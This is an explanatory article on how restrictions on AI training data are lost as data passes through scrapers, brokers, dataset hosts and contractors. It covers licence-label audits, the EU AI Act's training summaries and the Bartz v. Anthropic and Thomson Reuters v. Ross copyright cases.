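# Can restrictions on AI training data survive when the data passes through intermediaries and resellers?

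## How training data changes hands before it reaches an AI developer

AI developers train their models on large amounts of text, images, audio and video, much of which reaches them second-hand. A *training data restriction* is any rule that limits what they may train on, such as a statute, a copyright licence, a contract clause, a login page or a company's privacy promise to its customers. An *intermediary* is anyone who handles the data between its source and the developer, such as a scraper (a business that copies web pages in bulk), the host of a public dataset, a broker or a contractor. As data moves downstream, from its source towards the trained model, a restriction can be left out of the paperwork, or stay in it but bind only people who no longer hold the data. This is commonly called *data laundering*, though it is often unintentional.

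Developers know most about these routes, but for years they published little. The European Union's AI Act has partly changed that. Since August 2025, any company that places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of the content used to train it, and enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which runs *GPAI Training Transparency*, has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. The lab gives most of the summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta grades between C+ and D+. Despite their flaws, the summaries are the best public account of where the data comes from.

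### From the source to the developer

The simplest route has no intermediary. A developer runs a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic say their crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, respect robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what not to crawl, though Anthropic adds "where appropriate". In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI dates its crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either the oldest pages came from someone else's archive or the dates refer to the pages rather than the crawling. Developers also train on their own users' conversations, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs.

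Open datasets add at least one intermediary between the source of the data and the AI developer. OpenAI's summary lists Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web and lets anyone download the result. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl, along with datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two big sites for sharing code, data and models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family lists no public datasets.

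A site owner who blocks GPTBot does not also block Common Crawl. OpenAI says it also applies GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets when it can find the signals. The official form has a field for the opt-outs that outside suppliers honoured when they gathered their data, but all three companies use it to describe only their own crawlers and filters. Licences are also hard to trace. *Don't Trust the Label*, a 2026 study of how datasets pass into models and then into applications, found that most such chains include at least one item with no declared licence.

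Other companies, such as Bright Data, copy the web for a fee. According to Capstone's investor note *Third-Party Web Scrapers Poised to Benefit from Growing AI Training Data Demand*, developers hire these firms and buy licences from the big platforms partly to reduce their legal risk. If Capstone is right, developers use some intermediaries because of the restrictions.

Developers also get data from licensed aggregators, meaning publishers, platforms and photo libraries that sell access to work by many people. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) compiles publicly reported deals of this kind, including News Corp's with OpenAI (over $250 million across five years) and Reddit's with Google ($60 million a year). Of 24 major deals, 17 paid only the intermediary. HarperCollins is an exception, splitting $5,000 a title evenly with its authors. The Law Society of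 Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* predicts that developers will keep seeking bulk licences from large aggregators rather than deals with individual creators.

Developers have to give little detail about licensed data in the AI Act's public summary form. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission reasons that rightsholders are parties to the licences and so already know the details. This reasoning is fair for a newspaper group but much less so for Reddit, whose users wrote the posts but are not parties to the licences.

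A *data broker* collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Smart-home readings, social media activity and card purchases can all reach training sets through intermediaries, according to a briefing for the Virginia General Assembly. In *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*, Reuters reported in 2024 that a new industry of brokers was supplying AI companies. California now requires registered brokers to disclose whether they have sold data to an AI company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report private datasets from third parties, but none of them names a supplier. The Commission allows this because it requires names only for private datasets that are already publicly known.

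Contractors make data to order or label existing data. The labelling firm Scale AI pays crowds of annotators, and Mercor recruits specialists in particular fields. OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals to produce examples of office work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes workers whom the company engages through "data work platforms" to compare answers and test safety. Slator's *The Data Industry Making LLMs Ready for the Real World* describes how suppliers of this kind manage thousands of contributors across many countries. Any contributor could paste in a former employer's documents.

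The last route is synthetic data, which a model generates and a developer uses to train another model. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with specialised models it does not name, including other companies' models. Restrictions can be lost on this route if someone limited the use of the material that trained the older model, or if that model's owner forbids customers to train on its outputs.

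### The origin of "data laundering"

ZDNet's *Cyber-criminals boost sales through 'data laundering'* (2015) used the phrase "data laundering" for criminals disguising where stolen data came from so that they can sell it. Andy Baio, an American writer and technologist, applied it to AI in September 2022 in *AI Data Laundering*, an essay on his blog Waxy subtitled "How Academic and Nonprofit Researchers Shield Tech Companies from Accountability".

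One of Baio's cases was Make-A-Video, Meta's system for turning text into short videos. Meta trained it on a set of about ten million preview clips that university researchers had compiled by scraping the stock-footage company Shutterstock. Willison (2022), in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, put the clips into a public search engine. Another case was LAION, a German nonprofit that published very large lists of image links with captions. Stability AI helped fund that work, and LAION's lists supplied the training images for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Baio argued that copying is easier to defend when a university or charity does it for research, and that a company can then use the result without having done the copying.

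Baio showed who gained from these arrangements, but it is harder to say whether anyone designed them for that purpose. The evidence of intent is stronger in the Stability case, where the company put in money, than in the Meta case. A restriction can just as well disappear by accident, for example when a student merges forty datasets and leaves the licence field blank, or when a sales team reuses last year's contract and forgets a clause. The final buyer is in the same position whether the restriction was removed deliberately or lost by accident.

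Others have since used the term more broadly or more narrowly. Reddit used it in 2025 against companies it accuses of scraping its posts from Google's search results. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, a 2026 paper on detecting unauthorised data, uses it to mean rewriting a text before training so that tests on the finished model no longer recognise the original. All of these uses fit the broad sense, in which a restriction is lost or hidden as data passes through intermediaries.

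### How far each kind of restriction reaches

A contract binds the parties to it, so if a buyer resells the data, the next buyer owes the original seller nothing unless it has agreed to the same term. Careful sellers therefore insist on a "flow-down" clause that obliges each buyer to impose the term on the next. As a narrow exception, someone who knows of a contract and induces a party to break it can be liable for interfering with it.

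Copyright applies to anyone who copies a protected work, regardless of what they knew. In the United States, a copier's innocence can lower the damages, in some cases to $200 a work, but it does not excuse the copying. Exceptions permit some copying, such as fair use in American law or the EU's exception for text and data mining, and much of the litigation over AI concerns how broadly they apply. Copyright protects only the way a work expresses something, so it does not stop anyone from using the facts in an article.

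Trade secret law falls between the two. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company that receives someone else's secret is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret was obtained through theft or a breach of confidence. An innocent buyer is therefore not liable at first, but can become liable after receiving a warning letter. The owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so the law doesn't protect anything already on the open web.

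Whether a statute binds data intermediaries depends on which companies it covers. California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, applies to developers but not to the firms that sell them data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such rules generally address the companies that build the models, probably on the assumption that those companies have some knowledge of or control over their supply chain. By contrast, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers any private company that collects a person's biometric identifiers, such as a scan of face geometry, purchases them, or receives them "through trade". A buyer therefore has its own duties under the act, whatever the seller did.

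A company's privacy promise is legally enforceable only as a contract with the customer or under a statute that forbids companies to deceive people. In both cases, it binds mainly the company that made it.

Whether a restriction still has any effect at the end of a chain depends on four things. One is *reach*, meaning whether the restriction legally binds the party that ends up with the data. Another is *notice*, meaning whether that party knew of the restriction or could have found out. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain why finding out is hard. Nobody can tell from a file alone whether its owner licensed it or the people in it consented, and sellers are reluctant to let buyers look closely before paying, because a buyer who can inspect the data can also copy it.

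*Detection* is whether a rights holder or regulator can discover and prove that a developer used the data. Shen and colleagues point out that questioning a finished model cannot show whether anyone gave consent, and they expect complaints will have to come from insiders such as data workers and vendors. *Remedy* is what an enforcer can get after a breach, which may be money, deletion of the data, or deletion of the models trained on it, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

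### One photograph, three sales

Suppose Ana uploads a picture of her brother to a photo site. She keeps the copyright and gives the site a non-exclusive licence that lets it supply the picture to business customers. The site's privacy policy promises that nobody will train AI on members' pictures. The site sells an aggregator a bundle of pictures that includes Ana's and, to keep its promise, adds a clause to the contract that forbids AI training. The aggregator mixes the bundle with others and sells them all to a labelling firm under the aggregator's standard contract, which has no such clause. The labelling firm writes captions, then sells the captioned pictures to an AI developer with a warranty that it holds all the necessary rights. The developer trains an image generator on them.

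The contract term binds the aggregator, which agreed to it at the first sale. The aggregator breaks the term at the second sale, and the site can sue it for that. The site has no contract claim against the labelling firm or, after the third sale, against the developer, because neither agreed to anything about AI training. A flow-down clause would have been of limited help, because the labelling firm would then have owed the duty to the aggregator, which has already been paid and has little reason to enforce it.

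Ana's copyright lasts longer. The first sale is lawful because her licence to the site covers it. At the second, the aggregator cannot pass on more permission than it received, so the labelling firm's copies may infringe, and so may the developer's after the third, even though both believed they had paid for the rights. The outcome depends largely on how a court reads the clause against AI training. If the clause limits what the licence covers, copying for training falls outside the licence and infringes unless an exception applies. If it is only a promise attached to a full licence, breaking it is a matter of contract, and Ana may have no copyright claim downstream. The site knows about the clause but, as a non-exclusive licensee, cannot sue for infringement under American law. Ana can sue, but she has never seen any of the contracts.

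The privacy promise survives resale least well. At the first sale, the site arguably keeps its promise by adding the clause. At the second, a company that never made the promise makes it false by reselling the data, and by the third, the developer has no reason to know that the promise existed. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that breaks its own privacy promises, which here means the site, if anyone. Ana's brother never joined the site, so he received no promise. European data protection law may still protect him if it covers the companies involved, and the Illinois act may protect him if someone extracts a scan of his face from the picture.

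The developer also has no notice of the clause, because it receives only an image, a caption and a warranty. To learn of the clause, it would have to trace the picture back through two sellers and read a contract that neither is obliged to show it. Ana can't see where her picture went either. If the developer sells its model in Europe, its public summary of training data might mention private image datasets from third parties, without naming them. She could try to make the generator reproduce her picture, but a model can memorise an item without repeating it on request, so a failed attempt would not prove that the picture wasn't used. If she did find out and win in court, she might get damages, which the developer could try to recover from the labelling firm under the warranty. The model would stay in use unless a court or regulator ordered otherwise.

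## Licence labels on openly shared datasets

Ana's photo site banned AI training in a private contract that the developer couldn't read. Creators of openly shared datasets publish their terms with the data. On Hugging Face, the terms usually appear as a short label that the uploader picks, such as "MIT" or "CC BY-SA". A developer can rely on this label only if it was right to begin with and nobody has changed it since. Audits since 2023 have found that both conditions often fail.

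### Wrong labels on the datasets themselves

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and lawyers, ran the first large audit (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). It traced 1,858 text datasets back to their creators and recorded the licence each creator had chosen. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a catalogue of research, gave no licence for 69% to 72% of these datasets. By searching papers and code repositories, the auditors reduced that share to 30%.

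The auditors also report that 66% of Hugging Face's entries showed a different category of permitted use from the licence they had traced. About three-quarters of those mismatched entries were blank. Hugging Face had a usable label for 569 datasets. The label matched the auditors' finding for 260 of them, and nearly all the others allowed more than the auditors could find support for. If a blank counts as too permissive when the real licence forbids commercial use, then across the whole set, entries were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. The auditors think uploaders often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

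Licence terms also disappear when people merge datasets. Compilers combine hundreds of datasets into one collection, sometimes with conflicting licences, and often replace the original terms with stricter or looser ones.

A second audit by the initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), checked the licences of 3,916 datasets and the restrictions on their sources. By volume, 21% of the text, 26% of the speech and 33% of the video had a licence that restricted commercial use, but 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video had a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. The source restrictions on text often arose because a commercial AI model had written some of it. Those on speech and video came largely from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site.

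Those figures are high partly because the auditors counted terms of service as restrictions. Terms of service are contracts, and the auditors left open whether those contracts bind a developer further downstream. The figures are therefore better evidence of what the original sources asked for than of what a developer must obey.

### Following the labels downstream

Both audits examined only datasets. A group at Queen's University in Canada has since traced the labels into models and the applications that use them. Its early study *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of links between a model and an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The group's July 2026 study, *Don't Trust the Label*, counts complete chains, each with one dataset, one model trained on it and one application that uses the model.

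The researchers linked datasets to models using the Hugging Face field where publishers can list a model's training data. To find applications, they searched GitHub for code that names a model, then analysed the code's structure to confirm that it uses the model. They identified the licences in each application's repository with the program ScanCode. This produced 294,012 candidate chains. The researchers dropped those whose model served only as a base for other models, then another 32,161 that contained a licence they could not classify. The remaining 232,270 chains connect 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

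They sorted the licences into seven categories according to what each demands of a user.

| Category | Examples | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence text and credit |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Release the whole derived work on the same terms |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA, LGPL | Share adaptations on the same terms, often with more room to combine them with other code |
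| Machine-learning licence | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Obey bans on particular uses, such as surveillance |
| Creative Commons restrictive | CC BY-NC, CC BY-ND | No commercial use, or no adaptations |
| Public domain | CC0, Unlicense | None |
| Unknown | Blank, "unknown", "other" | Unclear; by default the owner keeps all rights |

The study measures two kinds of laundering. In *unknown laundering*, a dataset or model with no declared licence is used to build a model or application that has a definite one. In *category laundering*, both have declared licences, but the downstream licence lacks a category that applied upstream.

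Of the 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, 144,631 (62.3%) include at least one item with no declared licence. Where the dataset has no declared licence, the model still has a definite one in 88.8% of chains. Of the chains whose model has a licence, 24.9% end in an application without one.

A popular model counts many times in these totals. The study's opening example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Its label is Apache-2.0, but of its 21 listed datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. The model appears in 1,656 GitHub applications, so it could supply as many as 34,776 chains (21 × 1,656), or 15% of the total. The 62.3% therefore measures how often applications depend on unlicensed material, not the share of datasets without a licence.

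The researchers looked for category laundering, in which a licence category disappears along the way, in the 87,639 chains with a declared licence at every step. They found it in 32,901 (37.5%). Share-alike datasets begin 15,678 chains, and the application still has a share-alike licence in 739 (4.7%). Wikipedia's text, which has both a copyleft and a share-alike licence, begins 4,849 chains, and 86 (1.8%) keep both. Every category that imposes obligations survives from dataset to application in fewer than 7% of chains.

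Permissive licences survive in 95.1% of cases, but developers tend to choose MIT or Apache for their own software anyway. In the group's 2025 study, about 91% of the licences on the applications at the end of the chains were permissive. The survival rate is therefore close to what the researchers would have found if developers had never looked at a dataset's licence.

### Why the terms disappear at the model

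Most of the loss happens between dataset and model. Among the fully labelled chains, 23.9% lose a category only at that step, 5.5% only between model and application, and 8.1% at both. Of the individual categories, 65.4% carry over from dataset to model and 86.4% from model to application.

Once a model's publisher has replaced the dataset's terms with a permissive label, the application's developer has no restrictions left to drop. This happens to 93.1% of copyleft terms. Restrictions that reach the model can still be lost at the application. Machine-learning licences survive from dataset to model 55.8% of the time, but from model to application only 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 labelled applications built on StarCoder, a code-writing model with such a licence, 314 dropped the machine-learning licence category. Copyleft terms survive the first step only 0.9% of the time but the second 39.0%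 of the time, probably because programmers have dealt with the GPL for decades and have tools that check for it.

A model's publisher also has a harder job than an application's developer, because a model may be trained on dozens of datasets whose share-alike terms each require a different licence, and no single label can satisfy them all. The Queen's group suggests that publishers who face a condition they cannot satisfy choose the kind of licence they already know.

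Publishers that drop a dataset's licence conditions when they release a model may be within their rights. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the CC licences, explains in its guidance on AI training that the conditions apply only where copyright law requires permission. Share-alike applies only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, and the law has not settled whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data. If it is, a publisher that trains on Wikipedia must release the model under the same terms; otherwise it can use Apache-2.0 without breaking the licence. The ban on commercial use applies earlier, because it covers every use that needs permission, including the copying that training involves. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) acknowledges that its conditions do not apply to AI training in many cases but might in others.

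The step from model to application raises a similar doubt. An MIT licence on a program normally covers the programmer's own code and does not relicense a model that the program loads. But many machine-learning licences require applications to include the model's terms, whatever licence the rest of the code has. The study would count an application that did so as a survival, because an application can have more than one category.

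### A few datasets cause most of the trouble

In the researchers' ranking of unlicensed datasets, the top 10% accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence came from a dataset with none. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs, leads to 243 models, 208 of which have a definite licence, and through them to 1,709 applications. The Pile, a large collection of text, leads to 2,139 applications, and BookCorpus, a set of novels, to 1,695.

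This makes the problem look more manageable, since correcting a small number of dataset pages, rather than hundreds of thousands, could cover most of the affected models. Hugging Face is well placed to help because it hosts both the datasets and the models. The study recommends that it show the licences of a model's training data beside the model's own licence and warn when they conflict. Existing standards for machine-readable lists of components could hold this information.

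Correcting a dataset's licence label does not always make the data lawful to use. The people who compiled The Pile and BookCorpus did not own the texts, so they cannot license them, and The Pile originally included Books3, a set of pirated books that circulated under an MIT label. An accurate label would warn developers away from such a dataset, but it would come too late for models already trained on the data, unless their publishers changed the models' labels too.

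ImageNet is different because its owners publish terms, which allow only non-commercial research and education. A developer could find them by leaving Hugging Face and reading the project's own site, so the fix is to put the terms where people will see them. The study counts datasets labelled "other" as Unknown, along with blanks, so some datasets in that group may have real licences that its categories do not fit.

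### Permissive labels without the licence

Even when a licence label survives, the licence text and copyright notice may be missing. MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD licences allow almost any reuse on condition that the user keeps both, but a user cannot pass on a notice that the publisher never supplied. In February 2026, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues in the Queen's group tested how often publishers supply them. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, they searched the files of 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had one of these three labels.

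The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models had both the text and a notice naming a copyright holder, compared with 74.2% of applications. Even among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven had both. The researchers attribute the gap to the design of the two sites. GitHub users expect to find a file called LICENSE, while Hugging Face users fill in a field.

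The researchers then checked whether existing notices were passed on. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 links (27.59%), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (5.75%). Their method looks for exact wording, so it misses rephrased notices. Their file search also missed every licence in 6.4% of a test sample. Neither flaw is big enough to explain a gap of more than 90%. These results make the 95.1% survival rate for permissive licences somewhat less reassuring, because the label is passed on but its conditions mostly are not.

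The legal effect of a missing notice probably depends on who chose the label. A publisher who owned the data and labelled it Apache-2.0 would have trouble suing someone who relied on that label. If an uploader labelled someone else's data, the label gave no permission, and without a notice the user doesn't know whom to ask for it.

### What remains after the label has gone

All three Queen's studies depend on what publishers disclose. In August 2025, only 136,890 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, or 7.1%, listed any training data. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) counted about 2.9 million models on the site in May 2026. Publishers who list their data may be more careful than the rest, or their violations may only be easier to detect, so it is unknown whether publishers who don't list their data follow licences more or less closely. The count of datasets and models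 also excludes commercial models that never appear on the site.

The studies also count licence labels, which are only evidence of a dataset's legal position. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* that judging a dataset's legal risk requires tracing how it has been redistributed, as well as reading its licence terms. For a dataset on Hugging Face, that can mean following links through several code repositories, websites and papers.

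Copyright survives the loss of a licence label, just as Ana's copyright survived resale. Under a Creative Commons licence, the original licensor offers the terms directly to everyone who receives the work. If training on a share-alike text needs permission, a developer who downloads a copy mislabelled as MIT still needs to meet the share-alike terms. Contract terms are weaker here too. About 12% of the datasets in the 2023 audit contained output from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models with that output, but may not bind a developer who only downloads the dataset.

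An owner can therefore often still act, but has to find the use first, which is hard when a model's training data is undisclosed. The Queen's group advises owners who need compliance to require a login or a contract as well as a licence. In cases about ordinary software, courts have enforced open licences against people who ignored their conditions. In 2024, for example, a Paris appeal court awarded damages against the telecoms company Orange.

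## Copyright in books and legal notes copied by someone else

An author's copyright survives a wrong or missing licence label, so in principle an author can sue a developer who had no part in making the first unauthorised copy. Two American lawsuits have tested this. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the developer downloaded books that other people had pirated. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a contractor wrote training material using a legal database's notes and sold it to the developer. Copyright applied to the developer in both cases, but the judges disagreed on whether the training itself infringed it.

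### How pirated books became a public dataset

Shadow libraries are sites that offer books and academic papers for free without the rights holders' permission. One of them, Bibliotik, was a private site whose members swapped ebooks. In 2020 Shawn Presser, an independent developer, converted its collection to plain text and released the result as Books3. He wanted open researchers to have something like the book collections that OpenAI used for GPT-3 but never published. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that Books3 contains 196,640 books.

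EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, added Books3 to The Pile at the end of 2020. Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021. Meta trained its first LLaMA model on the Books3 part of The Pile, and Bloomberg used The Pile for its financial model BloombergGPT. Other compilers copied Books3 into newer collections such as RedPajama. The MIT label on some copies gave developers no rights.

A careful developer could have discovered this, because EleutherAI's paper on The Pile names Bibliotik as the origin of Books3. Anyone who saw only the label had no such notice. Authors took longer to find out. In 2023 Alex Reisner identified the books in the files for *The Atlantic*, which put a search tool online. The same year the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, forced the dataset's withdrawal, hoping to stop AI from becoming "an opportunity to launder copyright infringement". The withdrawal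 did not affect copies that developers already had.

### The ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in San Francisco in 2024. The evidence showed that, besides Books3, Anthropic had downloaded at least five million files from the shadow library LibGen in 2021 and at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror, in 2022. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It put all of this into a central library, from which its staff chose sets of books for training, and it kept pirated books that it had decided not to train on.

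Anthropic's defence was fair use, which American courts decide by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup applied these factors separately to each kind of copying.

Alsup ruled that training was fair use and "exceedingly transformative" because the model learned from the books to write something different. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books. Scanning the printed books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed. Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, because Anthropic could have bought those books and each download took the place of a sale. He added that buying a copy later would not undo the liability, though it might reduce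 the damages.

Under this ruling, a developer can infringe copyright by acquiring a book and still lawfully train on it. The developer is liable for the download even if it never trains on the book. The authors' copyright therefore still covered Anthropic's downloading and storage of books that had passed through several intermediaries, but it did not prevent Anthropic from training on them.

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone with an eligible book in the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror downloads, both of which had kept catalogues. He left out Books3, which was little more than a collection of text files, because its records were too poor to identify the books and their owners reliably. Authors whose books were in Books3 were left with the weakest claim because that intermediary had discarded the most information about the books.

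### What the settlement covered

American copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages without proving a loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 a work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list in *Bartz* had about 482,460 works, so a jury could have awarded anything from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before legal fees.

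To qualify for the list, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. Its owner also had to register it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The list has roughly one work for every fifteen of the more than seven million files Anthropic downloaded. Some of the difference is due to duplicates, but many books, especially foreign ones, were excluded because nobody had registered them in time.

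Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had taken from the two libraries and any copies made from them, except those it must keep as evidence. It did not have to delete or retrain any model. The owners gave up claims over Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025, but they kept any claims over what its models produce and did not license future training. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

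Unsurprisingly, the settlement did not require the models to be deleted. Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was lawful, which removed the main argument for a deletion order. The settlement's price still gives other developers a reason to check where their books came from, but a settlement sets no precedent, and Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges.

### Ross Intelligence and the LegalEase memos

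Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions and editorial material. Its editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and link each one to the passage that supports it. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. LawNext (2025) reported that, according to Thomson Reuters's complaint, Ross asked for a licence to Westlaw's content and went to the legal research company LegalEase after Thomson Reuters refused.

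HHR Art Law (2025) notes that LegalEase had been a Westlaw client. LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor, Morae Global. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes a guide with instructions for the writers to base their questions on headnotes but not to copy and paste them. Ross turned the memos into machine-readable form and trained its search engine on them.

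Besides wording from Westlaw, the memos gave Ross the editors' judgement about which passage answered which question, which was what Ross's engine had to learn. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the appeal court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), notes that the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 for copyright infringement and for inducing LegalEase to break Westlaw's licence, which bound LegalEase but not Ross (Skadden, *In AI Training Case Brought by Thomson Reuters, Court Denies Summary Judgment*, 2023). Only the copyright claim has succeeded so far.

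### Why buying through a contractor did not protect Ross

Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in Delaware, left most of the case for a jury in 2023. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against Ross on 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes Thomson Reuters had put forward, according to the ABA Journal.

Having someone else rephrase the headnotes did not help Ross. Rewriting a statement as a question can still copy it, so Bibas compared each memo question with the headnote and the underlying opinion. Ross's own expert had found that, for 2,830 headnotes, the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas found copying for 2,243 of these, where he thought no reasonable juror could doubt it, and left the rest for trial. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes his view that a question closer to the headnote than to the opinion was "strong circumstantial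 evidence of actual copying".

Ross also pleaded innocent infringement, which could at most have reduced the damages. American law generally doesn't allow that reduction when the published work carried a copyright notice, as Westlaw does. A notice on the original can therefore count against a buyer who received only the reworked version.

Ross's main defence was fair use. It argued that its customers saw only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes, and that intermediate copying should be lawful. Earlier courts had allowed some intermediate copying of software. Bibas answered that programmers in those cases had to copy code to reach the unprotected ideas in it, whereas Ross did not need headnotes to reach public opinions. He also found that Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw, harming both Westlaw's own market and a possible market for licensing headnotes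 as training data.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, criticises Bibas's reliance on that possible market. Nearly any use could in theory need a licence, so if lost licence fees always count as harm, a fair use defence starts at a disadvantage. The objection is weaker against the finding that Ross was competing with Westlaw itself.

### The Third Circuit's decision

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling. Reuters reported in *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026) that no US appeals court had previously heard a copyright case about AI training. So no US appeals court had by then ruled on training with shadow-library books.

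The three judges first held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, because choosing which point to summarise and which facts to include took the small amount of creativity that the law requires. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The dispute matters to anyone who trains on summaries of public documents, because if a short, accurate statement of a legal rule has to use much the same words as the rule, copyright in the statement comes close to copyright in the rule.

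On fair use, the judges accepted that training differed slightly from publishing headnotes for lawyers, but found it "minimally transformative at best" (opinion quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial ...*, 2026). Ross had trained the system for a product that did the same job as Westlaw. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

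Ross had hoped for more from an April 2026 decision in which the same court found that UpCodes, a site that republished building standards adopted into local building codes, was probably making fair use of them. Sterne Kessler (2026), a law firm that followed the hearing, points out that UpCodes did well partly because the owner of the standards had not proved that it was losing business, while Thomson Reuters had stronger evidence of harm.

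Montgomery-Reeves notes in a footnote that Ross did not dispute, for the appeal, that the copying by LegalEase and Morae Global was attributable to it, so the court did not need to decide when a buyer is responsible for its supplier's copying. A developer that bought finished memos without commissioning them could still contest that point. It would have a harder time denying its own copying, because loading the memos into a training system makes new copies of any protected text they contain.

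Copyright lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Ross's system found existing passages and wrote nothing itself, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this difference from generative AI. Madigan (2026) nevertheless thinks chatbot makers should be concerned, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The chatbot makers' best answer is probably that a chatbot has many uses, whereas Ross's engine had only one, which it shared with Westlaw. That answer is weaker for a specialised chatbot that competes with the publisher whose work it trained on.

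Ross has since asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Any award may be hard to collect because Ross shut its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and Sag describes the company as bankrupt.

### Whether the source of a copy should matter

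Developers argue that if training is lawful, it should not matter how they got the copy. Fair use exists for people who lack permission, so they say that lacking it cannot by itself count against them. They add that a model learns the same thing from a pirated file as from a purchased one, and that the author loses at most the price of one copy. They want courts to judge the download and the training together, because the download is only a step towards training. The Supreme Court gave the argument some support in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), when it doubted that a copier's bad faith has any role in fair use.

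Judge Vince Chhabria accepted much of this in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which he decided two days after Alsup's ruling. Meta had considered paying for books, then downloaded them from shadow libraries instead. Chhabria held that the downloads were transformative because their purpose, training, was transformative. He ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had not produced good enough evidence of harm to their market, but said that developers in other cases might well lose. He left open a claim that Meta had also uploaded parts of the books while downloading them over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users typically send each other pieces of a file.

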